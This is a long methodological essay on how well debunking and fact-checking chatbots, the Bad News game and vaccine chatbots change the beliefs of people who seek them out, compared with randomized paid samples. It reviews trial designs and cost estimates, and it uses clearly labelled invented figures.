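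A persuasion chatbot that always argues against the claim a person enters would push people toward the wrong conclusion on about half of these posts. DebunkBot has a milder version of this problem, which Dollman's proposed CalibrationBot would address.

Wack and Warren treat the requests as signs that users doubted the posts. Some users probably believed the post and wanted Grok to back them up. For them, a "true" verdict would confirm an accurate belief, and a "false" verdict would challenge a mistaken belief. Asking users to rate their belief in the post before they saw Grok's answer would separate these people from the doubters.

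#### Whether the answers change minds

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses differed by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

The researchers showed these participants fact-checks they had not asked for. People on X choose which bot to ask, and many probably choose one they trust, which could make them more receptive. Those who only want to win an argument may be less receptive. Wack and Warren did not observe whether people accepted Grok's answers, so the effect on people who ask for fact-checks is unknown.

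Any effect is probably limited to the person who asked, because few others see the answer. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

The bots may also draw people away from Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections that can appear under a post. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived than the earlier trend predicted. Other changes at X could have contributed to this. But if Grok did draw people away, its benefit to those who ask it questions is partly offset by the loss to the many more who would have seen a note.

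### The Bad News game, with and without random assignment

*Bad News* is a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fictional fake news business and tries to gain followers using six tricks, including impersonating well-known accounts, stirring up emotions and inventing conspiracy theories. Using the tricks is meant to help players recognize them later. The game is designed more to prevent false beliefs than to correct them, since it doesn't challenge any belief the player already holds.

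#### Players who found it themselves

In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) studied people who played a fake news game in the three months after its launch in February 2018. The University of Cambridge called the game a fake news "vaccine" in a press release, and the BBC and other outlets shared the link to it. Most players therefore probably came from news stories, as many of DebunkBot's visitors did.

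A few minutes into the game, players could agree to join a study. They rated the reliability of several posts from 1 to 7 before and after playing. One of the fake posts said that a small group of rich bankers was manipulating the price of Bitcoin. The researchers collected 43,687 responses, including 14,266 complete pairs. About a third of participants finished if each pair counts as one response, or about half if it counts as two. The dropout rate among all visitors was higher, because people who closed the game in its first minutes never saw the invitation.

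Three-quarters of the participants were male, 47% were between 18 and 29, 47% had a higher degree, and 59% were left of the political midpoint. Like DebunkBot's users, the players leaned left, but they were younger, perhaps because they chose a game instead of an argument with a chatbot.

On average, participants rated three fake posts at 2.61 before playing and 2.06 afterward, a drop of 0.55 points. Most already distrusted these posts, since 2.61 is well below the middle of the scale. Ratings fell by 1.06 points among the half who had trusted the posts more at the start, and by 0.19 among the other half. As with the climate rebuttals, regression to the mean will have exaggerated this difference.

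Roozenbeek and van der Linden had no control group because they thought it would be unethical to turn half of the visitors away from a free educational game. They used two real news posts as a partial check. Ratings of these posts hardly changed, which suggested that the game hadn't simply made people suspicious of everything.

#### Paid participants assigned to play it

In *Good News about Bad News* (2020), Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden then reported a randomized trial with about 200 paid participants from Prolific. Half played *Bad News* and the rest played *Tetris* for the same length of time. Everyone rated 18 fake posts before and after playing.

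| | Self-selected players (Roozenbeek and van der Linden) | Paid participants (Basol and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with both ratings | about 14,000 | about 200 |
| Male | 75% | 58% |
| Higher education | 47% | 20% |
| Liberal or left-wing | 59% | 61% |
| Fake posts in the main measure | 3 | 18 |
| Average drop after *Bad News* | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average drop after *Tetris* | – | 0.09 |
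| Published effect size (*d*) | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Basol and colleagues describe the effect sizes of 0.52 and 0.60 as very similar. This would be good news for anyone who wants to trust results from a public website, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. An effect size of this kind is the average effect divided by how much people's changes vary. The figures in the table imply a spread of

0.55 ÷ 0.52 = 1.06 points among the self-selected players, and

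(0.45 − 0.09) ÷ 0.60 = 0.60 points among the paid participants.

The paid group's changes probably varied less because each person's score was an average over 18 posts instead of three, so odd answers mattered less. The smaller spread makes the group's effect size look larger even though their ratings moved less.

Points on the scale are easier to compare. The game lowered the paid participants' ratings by 0.36 points more than *Tetris* did. If the self-selected players' ratings would also have drifted down by 0.09 points without the game, its effect on them was about 0.46 points. But the trial was small, and the margin of error around its 0.36-point estimate runs from 0.19 to 0.52, so the game's effect on people who sought it out could have been slightly smaller than its effect on the paid participants, or more than twice as large. The studies also used different posts, which could account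 for some of the gap.

The *Tetris* group shows that drift made up only about a fifth of the paid participants' drop. If the same was true of the public players, most of their change was real. But the paid group wasn't a cross-section of the public either, since it was just as left-leaning as the group that had come through the news.

#### A problem that neither study caught

The larger problem was what the researchers had measured. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the trial four times with a total of 353 psychology students, using 24 false posts and eight true ones. Belief in the false posts fell after the game in all four replications, but belief in the true posts fell as much or almost as much. Overall, the game made the students more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false.

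The original public study did not find this, perhaps because its two real posts were about Donald Trump's wish for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union. Both were major news, so players would have known the posts were true whatever the game had taught them. Roozenbeek and van der Linden acknowledged that familiarity might have affected these ratings.

The evidence since then is mixed. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports two large experiments in which players became better at telling manipulative posts from others. Trust in real news fell slightly in one experiment. In the other, it fell for one set of posts and rose for another. The result seems to depend partly on which true posts researchers choose. Even a randomized trial would miss a loss of trust in real news if it measured only false posts, because general suspicion would look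 like success.

### Which patterns recur

On all three sites that ask for two ratings, only a minority of people give both. About a tenth of DebunkBot's visitors did, as did less than 1% of the people Skeptical Science invited. The share of the game's visitors who did so is unknown, but at most about half of those who joined its study finished. These percentages can't be used to rank how well the tools hold people's attention, because each is measured from a different starting point.

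Users of all three sites also tend to need correction less than the public does. DebunkBot's known users belong to a group that is less prone to conspiracy beliefs, most of the Skeptical Science participants already accepted the climate facts, and the average *Bad News* player already distrusted the fake posts. People found the three sites in different ways, through news stories or web searches, so the pattern probably reflects who looks for such tools as well as who happens to hear about them.

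On average, users of the climate site and the game believed the false claims less afterward, and more DebunkBot users became less certain of their theory than became more certain. Randomized trials with other people are evidence that at least part of the change was real for DebunkBot and the game, but there is no such evidence for the climate rebuttals.

Belief in true statements fell on the climate site and in most of the experiments with the game. DebunkBot asks only about the one belief the user enters, so nobody knows whether its users also come to doubt true statements. Its operators could check by adding one true but less familiar statement to both sets of ratings.

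DebunkBot's users lean strongly Democratic, and the game's players also leaned left, but Republicans outnumbered Democrats among the people who asked Grok for fact-checks. DebunkBot's skew is therefore probably due more to its publicity, its presentation and the effort it takes to use than to a general unwillingness among Republicans to have an AI check a claim.

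## How to compare seekers with randomized paid samples

DebunkBot's public users lowered their ratings at least as often as paid participants did, but we can't tell from this whether the chatbot works as well on public users. A website's before-and-after figures and a trial's effect size are different quantities, and they describe different people.

### What a trial's average can hide

A trial's average effect is a weighted average of the effect among seekers and the effect among everyone else.

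*Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version, in which people choose among any number of options. The average effect is then the average of the effects in each group of choosers, weighted by group size.

The smaller the share of seekers in a sample, the less we can learn about them from the average effect. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by about 13 points more than the control dialogue. Suppose that 2% of the participants (an invented figure) would have visited a site like DebunkBot. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on everyone else would be 13.3 points. If it lowered their belief by 40 points, its effect on everyone else would be 12.4 points. The average is 13 points in both cases, so we could not distinguish between them even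 with a perfectly precise estimate of it.

So the average alone is compatible with almost any effect among seekers. Extreme differences between seekers and other people are unlikely, but we need other evidence to conclude that.

### What a website's average contains

A public site can report how far its completers' ratings fell. That number has two parts:

average fall on the site = effect among seekers who finish + fall that would have happened anyway.

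The last term is the average amount by which completers' ratings would have fallen over the same length of time without any debunking. Some ratings would still have changed, because people are careless with sliders, drift away from extreme answers or stop playing a role. The term is negative if ratings would have risen on average.

In a trial, researchers estimate this term from the control group and subtract it, which they can't do for a website without a control group.

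Two hypothetical websites show how misleading the raw fall in belief can be. In the trial used for comparison, belief falls by 14 points in the debunking group and 2 in the control group, so the effect is 12 points.

At site A, 20 of every 100 completers only pretend to believe their theory. They enter 90 at the start, then drop the act and enter 40, as they would have done after any conversation. The other 80 are sincere, and the chatbot lowers their belief by 10 points. The average fall is

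(20 × 50 + 80 × 10) ÷ 100 = 18 points,

but the chatbot caused only 8 of them.

At site B, 40 of every 100 completers carelessly give a first rating that is too low. Without any debunking, their second rating would have been 15 points higher than their first. The chatbot makes everyone's second rating 15 points lower than it would otherwise have been, so these 40 give the same rating twice, while the other 60 drop by 15 points. The average drop across all 100 is 9 points.

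| Invented figures, in points | Trial | Site A | Site B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average fall after debunking | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| Fall that would have happened anyway | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| Effect of the chatbot | 12 | 8 | 15 |

Ranking the chatbot's performance by average fall in ratings alone would reverse the correct order. The row of average falls is also incomplete for DebunkBot, because Dollman reports how many users' ratings fell but not the average fall.

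The formula also covers only seekers who finish the conversation. If the chatbot lowers belief by 12 points among the half who finish and by 4 among the half who leave partway, its average effect on everyone who began is 8 points. Adding a control group alone would not fix this, because the people who left would still have no second rating.

### Effects per completer and per visitor

About one in ten DebunkBot visitors finished. If the chatbot lowered completers' belief by an average of 12 points (again an invented figure) and did not change anyone else's, the average drop across all visitors would be about 1.2 points.

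The effect per visitor would be higher if people learned something before leaving. Imagine that another ten of every 100 visitors read the first reply and then close the page, and that the reply lowers their belief by 9 points. The effect per visitor is then

(10 × 12 + 10 × 9) ÷ 100 = 2.1 points.

Nine points would be a little less than a single message achieved with the paid participants in *Just the Facts*.

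Someone deciding whether to have the conversation will care about the effect per completer. The effect per visitor is more useful to the people who run the site, because a weaker conversation can do more good overall if more visitors finish it. If a version with one short message lowered belief by only 9 points but three in ten visitors read it through, the effect would be 2.7 points per visitor, more than twice the original 1.2.

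Many visitors don't hold a false belief, so an average over all visitors understates the site's effect on those who do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 visitors believe their theory, 20 of those believers finish, and the chatbot lowers each finisher's belief by 12 points. The average drop is 0.24 points per visitor but 2.4 points per believing visitor. To calculate the second figure, DebunkBot would need to ask visitors about their belief before people start leaving.

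Medical researchers and economists similarly distinguish the effect of offering a treatment from the effect of using it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital trial, patients used a free chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access, so the average effect of offering it includes many people who never opened it.

Nearly everyone who starts the conversation in a paid trial finishes it, so the trial's result is close to an effect per completer. Comparing that result with a website's effect per visitor would make the website look about ten times weaker, mostly because nine in ten visitors did not complete the conversation.

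### What the trials predict for seekers

If the chatbot's effect depends on traits that researchers have measured, and seekers differ from paid participants in those traits, the trial results can at least suggest whether the chatbot will work better or worse on seekers.

Trust in AI has the best-supported link to the size of the effect. Costello and colleagues pooled Study 2 with the two experiments from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. The effect was about 2.1 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in new AI technologies, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.2. The dialogue still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

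Open-minded thinking, the willingness to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it, may matter too. Among 623 participants in the first 2024 experiment, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness. The researchers measured the trait about 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded. If that had happened often, the debunking group should have scored higher than the control group, and it did not. But the evidence for the link is thin, because in the team's Bayesian analysis the data were about as likely without a link as with one.

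In Study 2, Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect by education, party or initial belief, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences. The effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, with a margin of error from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. It was also 2.6 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of education, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

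These estimates give a rough forecast of DebunkBot's effect on the site's users. Study 2 had almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, while the site's known users included six Democrats for every Republican. If the party estimate is right and independents fall halfway between the parties, the site's political mix would make the effect a little over 1 point larger. If its users are one standard deviation more educated than the participants, that would make the effect 2.6 points smaller. With both adjustments, the predicted effect is within about 2 points of the trial's 13.

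Attitudes could make more difference. If the links with trust in AI and open-mindedness simply add up, the expected effect would be nearly 19 points for seekers who were one step more trusting and one standard deviation more open-minded than average, and about 7 points for seekers who were below average by the same amounts. Nobody has published either measure for visitors to the site, and it is hard to guess which way they lean. People willing to test a belief against an AI may be unusually open-minded, but some came to beat it, and a third of respondents withheld their data.

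In Study 2, the effect was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation weaker that participants rated the counterarguments they had already heard. How much they had heard or discussed those counterarguments made no detectable difference. Visitors who arrive expecting to beat the chatbot probably think the other side's arguments are weak, so it may work less well on them.

Seekers also know the chatbot's aim, and newer evidence suggests that this knowledge can reduce persuasion. *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference when participants were told the aim, but it could have missed a moderate one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that argued for positions on 60 questions of British policy. Some participants first saw a card with the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The estimated persuasive effect was lower for them on every question,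 by at least 2 points.

That consistency comes partly from the method, which pulls the estimate for each question towards the overall average. The researchers also chose questions on which AI had been especially persuasive before, and opinions about policy may respond differently from beliefs about what happened. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that people who know the aim will be just as easy to persuade. It doesn't show how seekers would respond, because these participants, like those in *Just the Facts*, learned of the aim only after signing up.

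### Why reweighting can't supply the motive

Researchers often reweight one sample to make it resemble another. They could give more weight to highly educated Democrats in a paid trial and less to Republicans without a degree until the sample matched the website's users, then recalculate the average effect.

This works if people with the same demographics respond in the same way whether or not they would have sought out the chatbot. But two Democrats of the same age, with the same degree and the same theory about Kennedy's death, may respond differently if one signed up for a survey to earn a few dollars and the other read about DebunkBot and wanted to see if they could out-argue it.

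Take 1,000 paid participants who match the typical website user on every demographic measure, and imagine that 20 of them would have visited the site. The chatbot lowers belief by 4 points among those 20 and by 14 among the other 980. The average for the whole group is

(20 × 4 + 980 × 14) ÷ 1,000 = 13.8 points.

Reweighting can give this group more weight, but it treats everyone in the group alike, so it would predict an effect of 13.8 points on the website, where the true effect is 4.

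Reweighting the *Just the Facts* sample by party and education would probably change the result very little, because the effect varied little with either. That stability would show only that those two traits don't matter much. It wouldn't show whether people's motives matter.

Researchers could improve the comparison by asking seekers and paid participants about their motives, trust in AI and open-mindedness before the conversation, then weighting on the answers. The groups would still differ in motivation, because saying in a survey that you would like to test a belief takes less commitment than finding a website and doing it.

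### Randomizing the visitors themselves

The most direct solution is a randomized trial on the public site. After visitors describe and rate a theory, the program would randomly assign half of them to the debunking dialogue and the rest to a conversation about something else. Everyone would then rate the theory again, and the comparison group would get the debunking dialogue afterward. Both groups would have come to the site for the same reasons, so the difference between their second ratings would estimate the chatbot's effect on seekers.

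Because the comparison group only has to wait, this design avoids the ethical problem that Roozenbeek and van der Linden saw in turning visitors away from *Bad News*. Keeping the comparison group on the site would be harder. If 50% of the debunking group and 30% of the comparison group gave a second rating, the trimming method that Costello and colleagues used in their trials on recent events would remove 40% of the debunking group's ratings. The resulting range of effect estimates could be too wide to be useful.

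Fewer people would leave if the wait were shorter. DebunkBot already ends with a page of questions about age, education and politics. The site could show it to the comparison group before their second rating and to the debunking group after theirs. This would detect careless use of the slider and changes in ratings that come from asking twice. It would not work as well for people who pretend to believe a theory, since they would probably keep pretending until they had talked to the chatbot. An unrelated conversation might be a better test for them, but more visitors would leave.

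DebunkBot had enough traffic for such a trial in its first four months, when it collected roughly 2,000 usable conversations. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points in the second ratings, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish an effect the size of Study 2's from one half as large. The site would need more traffic if the wait drove many people away.

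### Letting some participants choose

A trial on the website would include only seekers. To compare them with other people in a single study, researchers can let some participants choose their treatment. Medical researchers developed this approach for patients with strong preferences, and Srinivasan traces it to a proposal from 1989.

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) brought the idea to political science in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*. Their design is an ordinary randomized trial with an added group whose members choose their own treatment. To test a debunking chatbot this way, researchers would randomly assign participants to the debunking dialogue, the control dialogue, or a free-choice group whose members pick one of the two.

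In the free-choice group, people who pick the control dialogue have the same experience they would have had if the computer had assigned them to it. So if the free-choice group's average differs from the assigned control group's, the people who picked debunking must account for the difference. Imagine that belief falls by 13 points with assigned debunking, by 1 point with the assigned control and by 3 points in the free-choice group, where a quarter of people pick debunking. Then

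effect among seekers = (3 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = 8 points, and

effect among everyone else = (13 − 3) ÷ 0.75 = 13.3 points.

The weighted average of the two is 12 points, the same as the ordinary trial result of 13 − 1.

Knox and colleagues show that this calculation needs only random assignment and the assumption that a treatment affects a person the same way whether they chose it or a computer assigned it. That assumption may not hold for a chatbot, because someone who asked to hear the case against a theory might read it more carefully than if a survey had presented it without asking.

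A bigger practical problem is that the calculation divides by the share of people who choose debunking. If the difference between the free-choice and control groups has a margin of error of 2 points, the margin for seekers is 8 points when a quarter of people choose debunking and 40 points when one in 20 does. Since few believers are likely to choose debunking, a trial of this kind might need many thousands of participants.

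Researchers make better use of the sample if they ask all participants what they would prefer before assigning them. They can then compare the debunking and control groups directly among people who said they wanted debunking. Arceneaux and Johnson used this method, which they call the participant preference design, in some of their studies of partisan television news.

However, people don't always choose what they say they want. In June 2014, Knox and colleagues asked 3,023 American adults which of four television programmes they preferred: a left-wing news show, a right-wing one, a cookery show or a documentary series about unpleasant jobs. After some unrelated questions, they let a random half choose a clip to watch and assigned one to the rest. Among people allowed to choose, 91% of those who had said they preferred entertainment chose it, compared with 83% for news from their own political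 side and 78% for news from the other side.

People who switched also responded differently. Those who had said they wanted entertainment but then chose news from their own side rated it 0.07 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who had wanted it all along. Researchers therefore can't treat switching as random error. Knox and colleagues recommend collecting both stated preferences and real choices, then calculating the range of effects that fit the data.

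### What choice-based trials found about partisan news

Arceneaux and Johnson's book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* reports that partisan news has less influence when viewers can choose what to watch. Fewer people see it, and its viewers already have stronger political views. The people most likely to be swayed are also the most likely to avoid it. If debunking chatbots follow the same pattern, paid trials will overstate the chatbots' effect on seekers.

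But de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, found that partisan media could influence both their regular audience and people who would otherwise have avoided them. So people who choose a message are not always hard to persuade.

For a believer, debunking is more like news from the other political side, and findings on the effects of such news conflict. Arceneaux and Johnson report that making people watch opposing news hardened their views, while de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that it could bring the two sides closer together.

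The best parallel to DebunkBot's sincere believers is the 12% of partisans in the study by Knox and colleagues who said they would choose news from the other side. A simple analysis suggested that even these people thought less of the media after watching opposing news than after watching entertainment. But once the researchers allowed for the gap between stated and real choices, the range of possible effects was centred on zero, so they could not tell whether people who would really choose opposing news reacted well or badly to it. Even a clear answer would not have shown whose beliefs changed, because the study measured feelings about the media and willingness to discuss the clip.

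### Measuring how willing people are

Dividing people into seekers and everyone else ignores how strongly each person wants to take part. Srinivasan asked participants for the smallest payment, between 10 cents and 2 dollars, that they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement. A computer then drew a wage at random. Anyone who had asked for that wage or less received it and entered the trial, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer.

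Srinivasan then randomly showed 823 people an advertisement for gun control, one against it, or one about texting while driving. On average, the advertisement for gun control had no clear effect. Among the third of participants most willing to watch, it raised gun laws by 0.33 places in their ranking of five issues. The margin of error around that estimate almost included zero, so this is weak evidence of an effect concentrated among willing viewers. The advertisement against gun control reduced support for gun control by similar amounts whether or not people were keen to watch.

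Srinivasan's method also avoids a weakness of choice-based trials, whose results depend on the alternative that researchers offer. People with a mild interest in debunking may pick a chat about cats and dogs instead, but many of them will pick debunking over a dull questionnaire. The "seekers" in the two trials would be different groups, so the chatbot could appear to work better on seekers in one trial than in the other. Measuring how much people would need to be paid to talk to the chatbot would avoid this, though money may be a poor stand-in for the curiosity and effort that bring someone to a website.

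### The nearest study of chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a choice-based trial of a debunking chatbot. The closest trial is about emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. A computer then assigned each person a partner regardless of their choice, and told them whether it was an AI or a human before a five-minute text conversation.

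Among the 944 people in the final analysis, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. An average over everyone would have hidden this difference. It could mean that people who choose an AI are different, or that people enjoy a conversation more when they get what they asked for. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not randomize the choice itself. The distinction doesn't matter for a website, since all its visitors have chosen to be there, but it does matter for someone who is handed the chatbot by a relative, who would benefit only if the choice itself made no difference.

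It is unclear how far this result applies to debunking. Feeling supported depends heavily on what a person thinks of the listener, whereas debunking dialogues seem to work mainly through facts and arguments. Shi and colleagues also found that talking with the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a human. If debunking chatbots have the same effect, a trial can increase the share of its own participants who would seek one out.

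Existing debunking trials would need few changes to make this comparison. After participants rated their theory, researchers would ask whether they would rather talk with an AI that argues against it or one that discusses something else. The researchers would then assign most participants at random and give the rest the AI they preferred.

Seekers in a paid experiment would still be survey takers who picked an option on a screen. Srinivasan notes that there is little direct evidence on whether choices in experiments predict what people do elsewhere. Researchers could gather some evidence by running the same chatbot in a randomized trial on a public website. If its effect on visitors matched its effect on paid participants who had chosen debunking, researchers could use such participants to estimate how well a new chatbot would work on visitors before putting it online.

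## Reaching people who do not come on their own

A public chatbot can help only the believers who open it, and DebunkBot's makers conceded in 2024 that few entrenched believers were likely to do so. Imhoff objected in DW that the trial, too, covers only people willing to join a study and be contradicted by a chatbot.

Willingness to be contradicted probably mattered less in the trial than Imhoff implies, because participants didn't know the chatbot would contradict them until it did, and few of them left. It matters much more on a website called DebunkBot, where people can tell beforehand that they will be contradicted and stay away.

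Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, predicted in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* that new conspiracy theories about debunking chatbots would emerge and scare off the people the chatbots are meant for. Nobody has tested this, but some participants in the paid trial already thought that liberals program all AI chatbots.

### Proposals for taking the chatbot to believers

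According to The Star, the DebunkBot team has considered reaching people who would not seek out the chatbot by posting links in forums where people share conspiracy theories, and by buying advertisements that appear when someone searches for a related term. Rand thought a chatbot in a doctor's office could correct false beliefs about vaccines. He also advised handing the phone to a relative who believes a conspiracy theory.

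Nobody appears to have published click or completion rates for a debunking chatbot promoted in any of these ways. The proposals would probably reach different people. A search advertisement reaches people who are thinking about the theory, but they may not believe it. In a survey of people who had reached Skeptical Science through a Google search, two-thirds already agreed with the climate science. A forum should contain a higher share of believers, but they may see a link to the chatbot as an insult, and the moderators can delete it.

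A chatbot offered in a clinic can reach people who aren't curious about conspiracy theories. The University of Maryland's *UMD researchers will use AI to help boost HPV vaccine confidence* describes plans to test a chatbot in Baltimore clinics, including pediatricians' offices, after an online trial that compares it with a standard government pamphlet. But people often ignore a tool that a clinic gives them. In the hospital trial mentioned earlier, patients used a free chatbot before only about one in six of the visits for which they had access.

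### What happened when researchers bought advertisements

Political campaigns have the same difficulty. Rand, who has also tested chatbots that argue for election candidates, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that these chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divided persuasion into two necessary steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and measured both. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

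Two survey experiments with 10,417 people measured acceptance. In the first, one group talked with a chatbot that argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Compared with an unrelated video, each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment used a newer model, three policy issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no consistent advantage over the videos.

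To measure the first step, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They later ran a second campaign that offered a $1 gift card for a conversation.

| | Unpaid conversation | $1 for a conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Clicks | 650 | – |
| People who took the survey | – | 248 |
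| Conversations with at least one message from the user | 55 | 102 |
| Share of those who saw the advertisement | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Cost per conversation | $3.68 | $2.64 |

Without payment, one person in 264 wrote anything to the chatbot. Only 8.5% of those who clicked did. That is close to the tenth of DebunkBot's visitors who completed a conversation, but it is a worse result because the 8.5% includes anyone who sent even one message.

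Offering a dollar seems to have tripled the response, although the researchers ran the two campaigns a month apart and did not randomly assign people to them. The offer also attracted people who wanted only the money. In 59% of the paid conversations, the user wrote nothing, whereas the median participant in the survey experiments sent four messages and wrote 90 to 100 words.

These prices aren't high by the standards of public information campaigns. At $3.68 each, conversations with 3,000 people, roughly the number who finished on DebunkBot in its first four months, would cost about $11,000. But if only one in ten of the people who replied held a false belief (an invented share), each conversation with a believer would cost about $37, and some believers would leave before the end.

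#### The cost of changing one mind

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the price of a conversation by the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. The cost was $74 with the unpaid advertisements and $53 with the paid ones, and would be $48 if people were recruited through Prolific, a survey company. The estimate for an ordinary YouTube video advertisement is $100.

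The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect the researchers assumed would survive on YouTube, since people pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in an experiment. The median estimate from 12 experts was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With 14%, I calculate that the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far below any of the chatbot figures.

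The researchers' choice makes sense for avoiding underestimates of the danger from chatbots, which was their aim. It is less suitable for deciding how to spend a debunking budget. In their transcripts, Prolific participants were also more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta, which is a reason to doubt that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

Scale is another limit. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might yield 57,000 votes, if the response rate held.

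Models have become more persuasive since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Doubling a model's persuasiveness halves the cost of changing a mind, but it has no effect on the 263 out of 264 people who never write to the model.

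### Offering a chatbot to parents in China

An offer trial measures both steps at once. Researchers randomly choose who receives an offer of the chatbot, leave those people free to ignore it, and later measure the outcome for everyone in both groups. If the offer affects only people who take it up, then

effect of the offer = share who use the chatbot because of the offer × average effect on those people.

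The researchers compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't, so the comparison stays fair even if the people who use it are unusual. The first group includes people who never open the chatbot, which pulls the average effect towards zero.

The best example is *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes to usual care or to two weeks' access to a chatbot that answered questions about the HPV vaccine, using information from Chinese health authorities. Coordinators resent the chatbot link every four days. The analysis covers 2,671 parents.

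Uptake of the chatbot was very high. The researchers matched 81% of the parents in the chatbot group to records of its use. Users typically logged in only once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects.

After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those in usual care. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed vaccinations for 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the usual-care group (0.1%). The groups differed much more in consultations, with 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group asking a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in usual care.

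#### Did the chatbot cause all of this?

The 5.3-point difference in vaccinations and bookings is the effect of the whole offer, including the reminders. Dividing it by 0.81 gives about 6.5 points, which is the effect among users only if the offer had no effect on parents who never opened the chatbot.

Hou and colleagues' figures cast doubt on this. Among the 1,051 parents with a confirmed conversation, 69 (6.6%) vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment. In the whole group, 92 did so, which means the other 23 must have been among the 243 parents without a confirmed conversation. Their rate was 9.5%, about five times the rate in usual care.

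Many of those parents may have used the chatbot after all. The researchers note that some gave details that didn't match, and that another family member may have used it. But they acknowledge that repeated reminders could have increased interest in the vaccine. A trial with a third group, who received equally frequent reminders that linked to an ordinary web page, would separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the reminders.

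It is also unclear how much the chatbot persuaded parents. About 73% of them were already willing to vaccinate before the trial, and the chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness or on confidence in the vaccine. It improved knowledge by 0.7 points on a 10-point test. It most likely worked by helping willing parents to act, answering their remaining questions and telling them where to book. A chatbot could not help someone who believes in a 9/11 plot in this way, because that person has no partly made decision to act on.

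#### Why so many parents used it

The offer had advantages over an advertisement. Class teachers recruited the parents, who had agreed to take an active part before receiving the link. The chatbot addressed a decision about their own child. Leesa Lin, one of the researchers, said in DW's *Can chatting to AI increase vaccination rates?* (2025) that parents trusted the chatbot more when credible health institutions introduced it.

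This is encouraging for a vaccine chatbot in a clinic or school. It may not apply to conspiracy theories, because an official introduction could put off people who think officials are part of the plot. A relative or a former believer might be a better messenger, but no trial has compared messengers.

### Requiring three minutes of conversation

The other HPV trial gave parents much less choice. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. One group received no message, and another read their government's material on the vaccine. The other two talked with a chatbot that encouraged vaccination, either in its default style or in shorter, more conversational replies. Parents had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting before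 they could continue.

All three kinds of message made parents say they were more likely to vaccinate. The written material had the largest immediate effect (*d* = 0.53), followed by the default chatbot (0.48) and the conversational one (0.33). *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (2025), an earlier analysis of 930 of the parents, reports these effects as roughly 12, 10 and 7 points on a 100-point scale.

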